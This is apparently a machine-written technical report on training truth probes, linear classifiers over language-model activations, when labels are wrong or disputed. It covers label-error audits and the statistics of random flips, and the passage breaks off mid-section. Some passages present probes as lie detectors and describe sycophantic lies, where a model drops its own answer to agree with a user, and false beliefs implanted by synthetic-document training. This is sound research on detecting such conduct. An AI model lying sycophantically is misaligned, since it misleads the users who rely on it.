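# Training truth probes when the labels are noisy or contested

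## What is a truth probe, and what does it learn from its labels?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity while it processes a statement to score how likely the statement is to be true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output doesn't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model may write something false because it never learned the fact, or it may do so even though the correct fact is represented internally, for instance when it plays a character or goes along with a user's mistake. A working truth probe could tell these cases apart, so it might serve as a lie detector.

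Most truth probes need labeled examples, with labels that come from an annotator, a reference work or another language model. Some of these labels are wrong, and others are disputed or concern questions that have no agreed answer. The effect on the probe depends on how it uses the labels, so this section starts with how probes are built.

### From statement to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

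In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train a probe using what is now the usual method, which leaves the language model unchanged. They run a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." through the model and record the activation at one layer, at the final full stop, because by that position the model has had access to the whole sentence. They label the activation 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. They repeat this for 1,116 statements about cities, half of them false, then subtract the average activation from each one, fit a linear classifier, and test it on 478 statements that they held back.

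Two classifiers dominate. The simpler one is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a mass-mean probe:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation of the statements labelled true, $\mu^{-}$ is the average activation of those labelled false, and $\theta$ is the probe direction. A new statement with activation $h$ gets the score $\theta \cdot h$, which measures how far $h$ lies along that direction.

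Logistic regression instead searches for a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that make the training labels as probable as possible under the model

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

These two probes use labels differently. In a difference-of-means probe, a label decides which of two averages an activation joins, and every statement in an average counts equally. In logistic regression, each statement changes $w$ in proportion to $(y - p)\,h$, where $y$ is its label and $p$ is the probe's current estimate. The change is small when $p$ is close to $y$ and grows as they move apart. An otherwise good probe's estimate is far from a wrong label, so a mislabelled statement changes $w$ a lot.

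With perfect labels, logistic regression and difference-of-means are closely related. Marks and Tegmark prove that if the true and false activations follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, then logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference-of-means direction. This correction for covariance helps the probe classify new data of the same kind, but it can also tilt the probe away from the direction along which the model represents truth when other features overlap with that direction.

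The direction ranks statements, and a threshold then divides them into true and false. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies a statement as true when $\theta \cdot h \geq 0$. Label errors can affect the ranking or the threshold without affecting the other, so a probe may rank statements well but have a misplaced threshold. The most common quality measure, the AUC, evaluates only the ranking. It is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The raw score is not a probability. A middling score could mean that the model is unsure or only that the probe is weak (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*).

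Researchers can also use $\theta$ as a steering vector by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark scaled theirs so that adding it once moves the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. When they added it while the model processed a false translation, the model's answer shifted toward "TRUE". Bad labels that change the probe direction therefore change the steering vector too.

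### Why the standard datasets are so dull

Much of this work uses a few collections of simple sentences, the best known of which come from Marks and Tegmark. In one, each sentence places a city in a country. Marks and Tegmark used cities of more than 500,000 people, leaving out city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that "China" at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is true. Another collection pairs Spanish words with English meanings. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked it by hand and deleted words with several reasonable translations. A third compares numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four").

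They deliberately chose uncontroversial facts that their models had very likely learned, so that they could study how a model represents truth without also testing its factual knowledge. They acknowledge that this choice has a drawback. When every true statement in the training set is also widely believed and easy to verify, no probe fitted to it can distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

The datasets rule out some simpler explanations of what the probes learn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of each statement. After training on number comparisons, the wording classifier scores 0.49 on Spanish translations, which is no better than guessing, while the probes score 0.97. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting how probable the text was. A negated statement can be probable but false, since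 the country the model rates most likely to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". On some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance.

### How far a direction carries

A truth probe trained on statements about cities is of little use if it works only on those statements, and recent evidence on how well probes generalize is mixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on simple statements carry over to logical variants and to question answering, though consistent truth directions appeared only in the more capable models. Poulis and colleagues found sharper limits in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect on statements of that kind but had an AUC near 0 on negated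 ones, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem went away in deeper layers, but probes there still generalized poorly between counting tasks. A probe trained on statements that count over two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that count over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements with typos, odd word order or translation into French. True and false statements became harder to separate, even for probes trained on the altered text, so part of the fragility comes from the model's representations.

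*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Their AUC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all these domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain may capture a blend of them. The blend depends on what distinguishes the statements labeled true from those labeled false, so wrong labels can change it.

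### Four kinds of label trouble

If a few spreadsheet rows get shifted and "The city of Lyon is in France" ends up marked false, that is a random label error. True and false statements may have different chances of being mislabeled, but a true statement about Lyon is no more likely to be mislabeled than a true statement about Madrid. The flip rate is the share of true statements marked false, or of false statements marked true.

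A systematic label error depends on the statement's content. An annotator who marks "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" as true does so because they believe it, and the next annotator may well believe it too. Hiring more annotators does not remove this kind of error. TruthfulQA, a question set that many truth-probe studies use, draws its questions from such misconceptions.

A contested claim, such as "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment," is one that informed people disagree about, so they won't all accept the same label. Even clean datasets can contain contested claims. Marks and Tegmark give "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as an example of a true statement. Most governments would endorse that label, but Russia, which annexed the city in 2014, rejects it.

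Disagreement between annotators doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is contested. Two annotators could easily disagree about "Platypuses are not venomous", although the matter is settled (males carry venom in a spur on the hind leg). Annotators can also agree on a contested claim. CommonClaim, a set of machine-written statements with human labels, records when its labellers disagreed. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements without disagreement, and these included "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true, although tomatoes are treated as a vegetable in cooking.

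All four kinds involve statements that can sensibly be labeled "true" or "false". Neither label fits a statement about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", but a two-way probe still has to classify it as one or the other.

### What is so, and what the model takes to be so

So far, "wrong label" has meant a label that is wrong about the world. Haller and colleagues define true and false the same way, and explicitly not by agreement with hidden beliefs. Marks and Tegmark start by asking whether a model *believes* a statement, but both groups train on labels about the world. The difference between truth and belief doesn't matter in the Paris and France example, because the model has surely learned that fact.

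Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that one of the field's flawed assumptions is that correct labels can stand in for the model's knowledge. Their example is the false statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Bissau may not have appeared in a model's training data, or the model may vaguely associate it with Congo. The label "false" is right for a probe meant to report facts, but for a probe meant to report what the model treats as true, it is wrong or at best matches nothing in the activation. These mismatches are systematic, since they are concentrated in obscure facts and in misconceptions that the model has absorbed. If an annotator shares the model's misconception, the label will be factually wrong but will match what the model treats as true.

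Truth probes can follow what a model treats as true rather than what is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, which claimed, for instance, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied truth probes trained on ordinary general knowledge with correct labels. For most of the implanted claims, the probes scored the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as gravity obeying an inverse cube law. However, a persuasive prompt had much the same effect on the probes, and models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim when challenged, so the probes may register something shallower than settled belief.

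*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that probes trained on correctness labels can follow the model's opinion. The paper studies probes for the correctness of a model's own answers, which are closely related to truth probes. Lu had four models answer maths and film questions several times, kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, and asked the model separately to judge whether each was correct. Difference-of-means directions were then fitted to the correctness labels alone on one subject and tested on the other. In all eight comparisons, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed (say, 197 for 14 × 14) above right answers that it rejected, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu selected these conflicts for the model's high confidence, so the results give little indication of how often the problem arises in ordinary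 use.

A truth probe may not measure even the model's opinion. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use truth probes to measure belief, but warn that the probes might instead track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, and that a falsehood built on a strong learned association produces internal states much like those for a recalled fact.

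Asking the model for its own labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because its answers shift with the phrasing of the question. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was *incorrect*. The models' replies separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.665. A direction in the activations, with the components that vary with the instruction removed, reached 0.802.

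*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a more cautious protocol. It samples five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role, and discards the question if the model's answer differs from the accepted one. For the remaining questions, the same label describes both whether a statement is true and whether the model believes it. Because these questions include no cases where the model is mistaken, a good score on them can't show which of the two a probe detects.

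## How often are true/false labels wrong or disputed, and why?

Audits of well-known datasets have found faulty labels in 0.15% to more than 20% of examples. Both the datasets and the audit methods differ. Some audits count only plainly wrong answers, while others include unclear questions, and several recheck only the labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. None of the audits below covers TruthfulQA or the simple sentences about cities and numbers that many truth-probe studies use, so they show only how often labels are wrong in similar material.

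### Rechecking the standard benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They couldn't check millions of examples by hand, so they first used a classifier to flag examples where it gave another label a much higher probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate was lowest for handwritten digits, at 0.15%, and highest for quick sketches, at about 10%. The three text collections had rates between 1% and 4%.

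These figures are minimums, because the crowd workers checked only the labels that the classifier had flagged. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, experts also reviewed 1,000 images that the classifier had not flagged and found problems with 16%, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. In most of these problem images (9% of the 1,000), the original label was right but a second label fitted the picture equally well. The experts preferred a different label in only about 3% of the 1,000.

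Correcting the label errors barely changed how 34 ImageNet models ranked on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks may learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. That would require the mistakes to follow a pattern, since no model can predict purely random errors in a test set it has never seen. The method may explain part of the reversal, however, because the corrected labels were proposed by ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18.

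Exam questions are closer than photographs to the statements that truth probes use. MMLU is a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, mostly collected from textbooks, exams and websites. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts reread 100 random questions from each subject and checked the original source where they could find it. Because the questions were picked at random and not by a model, the audit could also find errors that models share. The experts found faults in more than 9% of the sample, or 6.49% of MMLU after adjusting for subject size. This figure includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers or none, so the share of wrong answer keys is smaller. In virology, by far the worst subject, about 57% of the questions were faulty and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct.

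Gema and colleagues also report changes in model rankings, but some of these depend on very few answers. In virology, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first place to fifth once they left out the faulty questions. Only 43 questions remained, and with one more right answer Claude would have tied for first.

A wrong answer key does uneven damage when a researcher turns exam questions into training data for a truth probe. Suppose each question has four options, exactly one of them right. The researcher combines the question with each option to make four statements, then labels the keyed option true and the other three false. If the key is wrong, two of the four labels are wrong: the keyed statement is false but labelled true, and the right answer is labelled false. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, the flip rates are

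$$\text{true statements: } e, \qquad \text{false statements: } \frac{e}{3},$$

because there are three times as many false statements as true ones. With 6% of keys wrong, 6% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones carry the wrong label. Questions with two right answers widen the gap, since the second right answer gets the label "false" and no false statement gets the label "true".

### Questions written by experts

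Harder questions take more expertise to write and check. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present 2,500 specialist questions meant to challenge the strongest language models. They put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. It was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count. They had not expected reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

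The way the questions were chosen probably made matters worse. Phan and colleagues kept questions that the leading models of the time failed. Suppose 2% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and the models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes that 80% but keeps nearly all the questions with a wrong key, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Wrong keys then make up about 9% of the remaining questions. These numbers are illustrative, but any dataset that selects for questions models get "wrong" will collect wrong keys in this way.

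In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concern only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so the 73% of questions that did not pass unchanged is not an error rate. About half of those questions still had valid answers.

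After the repairs, models did far better on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's score on the text-only ones, for example, rose from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many of the original answer keys were wrong, but the evidence is partly circular because models had helped find the faults and suggest repairs.

The type of fault varied by subject. Among the mathematics and biology questions that did not pass, Zhai and colleagues judged more than a third of the answers to be wrong. For those in engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't tell whether the answers were right. Some of those questions may have no settled answer, but the result also depends on who was checking, because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, computer science and three natural sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists a further revision of the exam, HLE-Diamond,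 which has 1,000 questions.

Specialists also make mistakes in problems drawn from their own research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, collected from experts who had already worked out the answers. It kept problems that models could solve, so it lacks the filter that inflates errors in Humanity's Last Exam. On several problems, the strongest system tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to be wrong, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each wrong solution in a set of this size is 2% of the labels.

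The same check also found wrong answer keys in much easier material. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a review of the keys for several statistics exams. Reviewers manually checked each question for which at most one model had chosen the keyed answer. In a high-school exam, two of the 25 multiple-choice questions had wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The review found no wrong keys in a 40-question college exam.

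Checks of this kind catch a wrong label only when the models answer the question correctly. If the answer key reflects a misconception that the models have also learned, their answers will match the key and nobody will have a reason to recheck it. A dataset that passes may therefore still contain the errors that matter most for a truth probe, since the probe may also reproduce the model's misconceptions.

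### How good are labels from language models?

Models can also supply the labels, which is much cheaper than paying people. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compares models, crowd workers and experts on four datasets about factual consistency. The labels in these datasets record whether a text agrees with a given source, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. For example, the original annotators marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016.

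Nahum and colleagues had four language models label 160 examples from each dataset, using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the results. When this average disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers relabeled the example without seeing either label. They found errors in 6.2% of the paraphrase labels, 8.1% of the fact-verification labels, 16.9% of the summary labels and 21.2% of the dialogue labels.

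The models were not clearly more accurate than the original annotators. They disagreed with about 28% of the original labels across the four datasets, and the experts sided with the models in slightly under half of those cases. If every undisputed label is correct, the combined models were wrong on about 15% of the examples and the original labels on about 13%. But when the models disagreed with a label at above 95% confidence, the label was a human error more than two thirds of the time.

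Individual models varied a great deal. Against the revised labels, GPT-4 was 83% accurate, while the small Llama 3 model was 55% accurate, little better than chance. These figures are probably too high, because the experts never looked for errors that the models shared with the original annotators. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. On Chandra and colleagues' 50 physics problems, the best model of late 2026 made fewer mistakes than the experts who wrote the answers, but two open-weight models solved only 27 and 21. The best current models can probably label calculations very well, but that is weaker evidence of how well they label questions where a popular belief conflicts with the right answer.

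The two experts at first agreed on 76% of the disputed examples, and on 93% after discussing them. Much of their initial disagreement therefore probably came from oversight or different readings of the instructions, though one expert may sometimes have given way to the other. Crowd workers with no special training agreed only 60.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

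GPT-4 gave the same label under different prompts 85% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a model that is wrong about a topic may give the same wrong label under every prompt.

### Where the errors come from

The main causes leave different patterns in the labels:

| Cause | Example | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | The source gives B as the answer, but MMLU has C | Random, unless one source was copied badly |
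| Missing expertise | A chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam uses wrong molecular masses | Systematic, concentrated in hard topics |
| Outdated fact | A machine-learning quiz in MMLU reflects older practice | Systematic, concentrated in topics that change |
| Unclear question | An MMLU law question does not say which country's law applies | Systematic, because one reading becomes the only "true" one |
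| Automatic matching | A correct formula looks different from the reference formula | Systematic, mostly marking right answers false |
| Real dispute | Two reputable sources conflict on perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013 | No single label is right |

Whether an error counts as random also depends on what else is in the dataset. Gema and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong virology answer keys in MMLU came from errors in copying questions from a textbook. Such errors may have been equally likely to affect any virology question, so they could look random in a dataset of only virology questions. In MMLU as a whole, they are concentrated in one subject, and a probe could learn to associate that subject's vocabulary with the wrong label.

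Northcutt and colleagues describe the errors in their datasets as mainly systematic, but they use that word more broadly than this report does. Their method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, as when people mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players. With only two classes, true and false, errors that fit this assumption count as random label errors here. Zhai and colleagues provide evidence more relevant to truth probes, finding that the kind of fault depended strongly on the subject. Most flawed question texts in computer science had errors of notation or formatting, while the most common fault in biology was a wrong factual premise.

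When researchers train a probe on a model's own answers, a program usually decides which answers are right, and automatic matching can mislabel them. Chandra and colleagues asked for a number wherever they could, to avoid comparing formulas that can take many equivalent forms. They still found later that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one number was defensible. They changed the grading to accept the alternatives the models had given, which a simpler program would have marked false.

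Some corrections are open to argument. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a "draft" model proposes the next words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because the two run slightly different calculations on the hardware and rounding makes their outputs differ. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to "always", as the theory implies, but an engineer who measured the rate on a real machine could still defend the original answer.

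## What do random label errors do to a probe?

With enough data, random label errors don't change the direction of a difference-of-means probe. They pull the two averages closer together along the line that joins them, so the probe still ranks statements as it would with perfect labels. But this can require several times as many statements, and when statements are scarce, label errors can harm logistic regression more. Most of the evidence for this is algebra and general statistics. The main experiment covers 113 datasets, only a few of which concern truth.

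### Why the direction survives

In a set of 1,000 statements, half of them true, flipping 20% of the labels in each class at random leaves 400 true and 100 false statements labelled true, and 400 false and 100 true statements labelled false. The average activation is $0.8\mu^+ + 0.2\mu^-$ for the first group and $0.2\mu^+ + 0.8\mu^-$ for the second, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of true and false statements. Subtracting the second average from the first gives $0.6(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, which is the clean probe direction at 60% of its length.

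In general, let $a$ be the share of statements labelled true that really are true, and $b$ the share of statements labelled false that really are true. Writing $\tilde\theta$ for the direction that the noisy labels give,

$$\tilde\theta = \left[a\mu^+ + (1-a)\mu^-\right] - \left[b\mu^+ + (1-b)\mu^-\right] = (a-b)(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = (a-b)\,\theta.$$

When the classes are balanced and both have flip rate $r$, $a = 1-r$ and $b = r$, so the factor is $1-2r$. A fifth of the length remains at 40% errors and none remains at 50%. Above 50%, the direction reverses.

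This derivation works for any distribution of activations, so it applies to truth probes. It assumes that mislabelled true statements have the same average activation as other true statements, and likewise for false ones. Errors that follow a pattern can break this condition and change the direction. The equation describes averages over a very large dataset, so a small dataset adds sampling error.

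The flip rates need not be equal. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the statements is true, $r_+$ of the true statements and $r_-$ of the false ones carry the wrong label, and a share $q$ ends up labelled true. Then

$$a - b = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}\,(1 - r_+ - r_-),$$

which stays positive as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1. The earlier example of four-option exam questions with 6% of their keys wrong gives a factor of 0.92, so if those errors were random they would cost the direction only 8% of its length. Unbalanced classes fare worse. If one statement in ten is true and 30% of all labels are wrong, the factor is 0.16 and not 0.4, because nearly 80% of the statements labelled true are actually false.

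Shortening the direction multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But it changes anything that depends on the size of the score, such as the probe's confidence. Marks and Tegmark turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(\theta \cdot h)$. A statement that scores 4 with clean labels gets a probability of 98%, but with balanced classes and 30% label errors it scores 1.6 and gets 83%.

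### Whitening, and a threshold in the wrong place

Whitening a probe means using the covariance-corrected direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ in place of $\theta$. Marks and Tegmark point out that this amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s. Here $\Sigma$ measures how the activations vary within each labelled group. Label errors change it as well, because each group becomes a mixture of true and false statements and so spreads out more. But the extra spread lies only along the line between the two averages:

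$$\tilde\Sigma = \Sigma + \alpha\,\theta\theta^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, equal to $r(1-r)$ for balanced classes with equal flip rates. Inverting this matrix gives

$$\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\tilde\theta = \frac{a-b}{1+\alpha\Delta^2}\;\Sigma^{-1}\theta, \qquad \Delta^2 = \theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta.$$

The whitened direction also keeps its orientation and only becomes shorter.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, prove a version of this for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and the same label error rate. The classifier's boundary stays parallel to the ideal one at any error rate below 50%. They credit Lachenbruch with showing in 1966 that the method copes well with random errors when the classes are equally common, but they call that robustness "very much the exception".

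Random label errors can misplace the probe's threshold. Linear discriminant analysis sets the threshold from the midpoint between the two class averages and from how common each label is, and label errors distort both. The distortions vanish when the classes are the same size and have equal flip rates. When the classes differ in size, the threshold is almost always wrong, and more data doesn't correct it.

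Cannings and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data in which one class is nine times as common as the other. The larger class is centred at −1 on the horizontal axis and the smaller one at +1, and 30% of the labels are wrong. The ideal boundary is at 1.10, but their formula puts the boundary learned from the noisy labels at 2.02, well past the centre of the smaller class. Although the overall error rate rises only from 7.0% to 8.6%, the share of the smaller class that the classifier recognises falls from 46% to 16%. If true statements were rare in the training data and a truth probe's boundary shifted in the same way, the probe would rank statements well but still call most of the true ones false.

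Unequal flip rates can also move the threshold. Suppose the classes are balanced and annotators mark 40% of the true statements as false but never mark a false one as true. The midpoint between the two noisy averages then lies 64% of the way from the false average to the true one. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average of all activations before fitting a probe, which would help here. That average doesn't depend on the labels, so random errors can't move the threshold if a difference-of-means probe then sets it at zero. Zero is a sensible threshold only if true and false statements are about equally common.

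### The cost in data

Any average over a limited number of statements has some sampling error, which shifts it a little in every dimension. Flipping labels at random doesn't reduce this error, but it does reduce the distance between the two averages, so the sampling error tilts the probe further. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of statements. To make up for a direction that is $1-2r$ times as long, a researcher therefore needs about

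$$\frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}$$

times as many statements.

| Flip rate | Length of the direction | Statements needed to match 1,000 with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | about 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.6 | about 2,800 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25,000 |

If the researcher can't get more statements, random label errors make the probe worse. Suppose sampling error tilts a probe trained on clean labels 20 degrees away from the ideal direction. With the same number of statements, the tilt is about 31 degrees when 20% of the labels are wrong and 61 degrees when 40% are wrong.

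Learning theory gives the same factor for classifiers in general. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) starts from a classical bound on how many noisy labels are sufficient, which is $1/(1-2r)^2$ times the bound for clean labels. Having several workers label each example and taking the majority vote increases the number of labels by about the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the total. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no learner, even one that runs on a quantum computer, can reduce the number of examples by more than a constant factor. Real data may require fewer examples than the worst case.

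The factor is small at the error rates most audits find. If 6% of labels are wrong, about the share of faulty questions Gema and colleagues found in MMLU, a probe needs about 1.3 times as many statements. Purely random errors at that rate matter little when more statements are easy to write, as they are for facts about cities. They matter more when labels are expensive or when the error rate approaches that of untrained crowd workers on hard material.

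Random label errors also matter more when activations have many dimensions. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (El Firdoussi and Seddik, 2024) analyzes the scores of a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The paper assumes Gaussian classes and allows the number of dimensions to be comparable to the number of examples. Label errors multiply the average score of each class by 1 minus twice the share of wrong labels, just as they do the difference of means. Part of the spread in scores shrinks along with these averages, but the rest doesn't. The part that doesn't shrink is negligible when examples far outnumber dimensions, but a truth probe is often trained on about a thousand statements, with activations of several thousand numbers.

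### Why logistic regression is more exposed

With unlimited data and Gaussian classes that share a covariance, logistic regression would keep its direction too. After whitening, the activations are distributed symmetrically around the line that joins the two class averages. Random flips preserve this symmetry, so the best-fitting direction must lie along that line.

With few statements, a linear probe can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the probe can perfectly separate up to 4,097 statements, whatever their labels, unless the activations happen to line up in some special way. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a probe that fits every label misclassifies 20% of its training statements.

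Suppose "The city of Lyon is in France" is mislabeled "false". Its activation includes a component that tracks truth, which it shares with other true statements, and components specific to Lyon. If logistic regression changed the weight on the truth component to fit this label, it would fit hundreds of correct labels worse. It can instead put weight on the Lyon-specific components, but those weights add only random error on new statements. A difference-of-means probe gives the Lyon statement the same weight as every other statement in its average, perhaps 1/500.

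Unregularized logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two labelled groups, as Marks and Tegmark note. The statements closest to the boundary determine its position, and mislabelled statements are likely to be among them.

The usual way to limit how closely a probe fits wrong labels is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2023) shows why this helps, using least squares instead of logistic regression, on data with more dimensions than examples and some wrong labels. One part of the fit pulls the weights toward the difference between the true class averages. Another part pulls them in a random direction that fits the wrong labels, and it disappears when all labels are correct. Weight along the difference between the averages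 improves the fit to many examples at once, while fitting the wrong labels takes much larger weights, so a stronger penalty reduces the fit to the wrong labels first.

They simulated this with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 20% wrong labels, and the error on new examples fell as they increased the penalty. Their formulas imply that when the classes are compact enough, a strong penalty removes almost all the damage from any error rate below 50%. Their simulated classes were very far apart, though, with centres separated by about 14 standard deviations. A probe may not recover so completely when the activations for true and false statements overlap.

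A very strong penalty turns logistic regression into a difference-of-means probe. The weights become so small that the estimate $p$ stays near 0.5 for every statement. Each statement then contributes a term proportional to $(y - 0.5)\,h$ to the weights, and over a balanced training set these terms sum to a multiple of $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. Regularisation can therefore move logistic regression any part of the way toward the difference-of-means probe.

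The best penalty strength depends on the data. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites earlier work in which an infinite penalty was best for two Gaussian classes of equal size and a finite penalty was best for classes of unequal size. With an infinite penalty, a probe also loses the benefit of correcting for covariance.

Researchers normally choose the penalty by testing several values on held-back statements, and those statements may have wrong labels too. Random errors don't bias this choice if the flip rates are equal. A probe that is wrong about a share $R$ of statements disagrees with a share

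$$r + (1-2r)R$$

of the noisy labels, so the probe with fewer real errors also has fewer disagreements on average. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents this preserved ordering as the reason that learning from randomly corrupted labels works at all. Cannings and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that tuning needs no modification. The differences do get smaller, however. At 30% errors, a gap of 10 percentage points between two probes' real error rates becomes a gap of 4 points, and a small validation set can easily miss that.

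The effect of label errors also depends on how the language model arranges its activations. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) study image models trained without labels to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. They prove that under certain conditions the activations vary mostly along a few directions, and that these directions line up with the correct labels. A regularised linear classifier trained on these activations then learns the correct labels and can hardly memorise the wrong ones, because the activations vary too little along the remaining directions.

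Xue and colleagues studied models that learn differently from language models, but simple truth datasets may meet the same condition. Marks and Tegmark found that in their curated datasets, the two directions along which the activations vary most separate true statements from false ones. They designed those datasets to vary little in anything except truth. In a more varied dataset, topic and wording could easily account for more of the variation, which would leave a probe less protected against random label errors.

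### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest experiment on random label errors in language-model probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. In some tasks, the probe predicts whether a text mentions a living room, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether a message is spam. A handful of tasks, including some built from TruthfulQA and from school science questions, are close to truth probing because the probe predicts whether an answer is correct.

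They randomly flipped training labels at 11 rates from 0 to 50% and tested the probes on uncorrupted labels. Training sets had at most 1,024 examples, while each Gemma-2-9B activation has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe had enough parameters to fit every wrong label. They regularised the logistic regression, choosing from ten penalty strengths.

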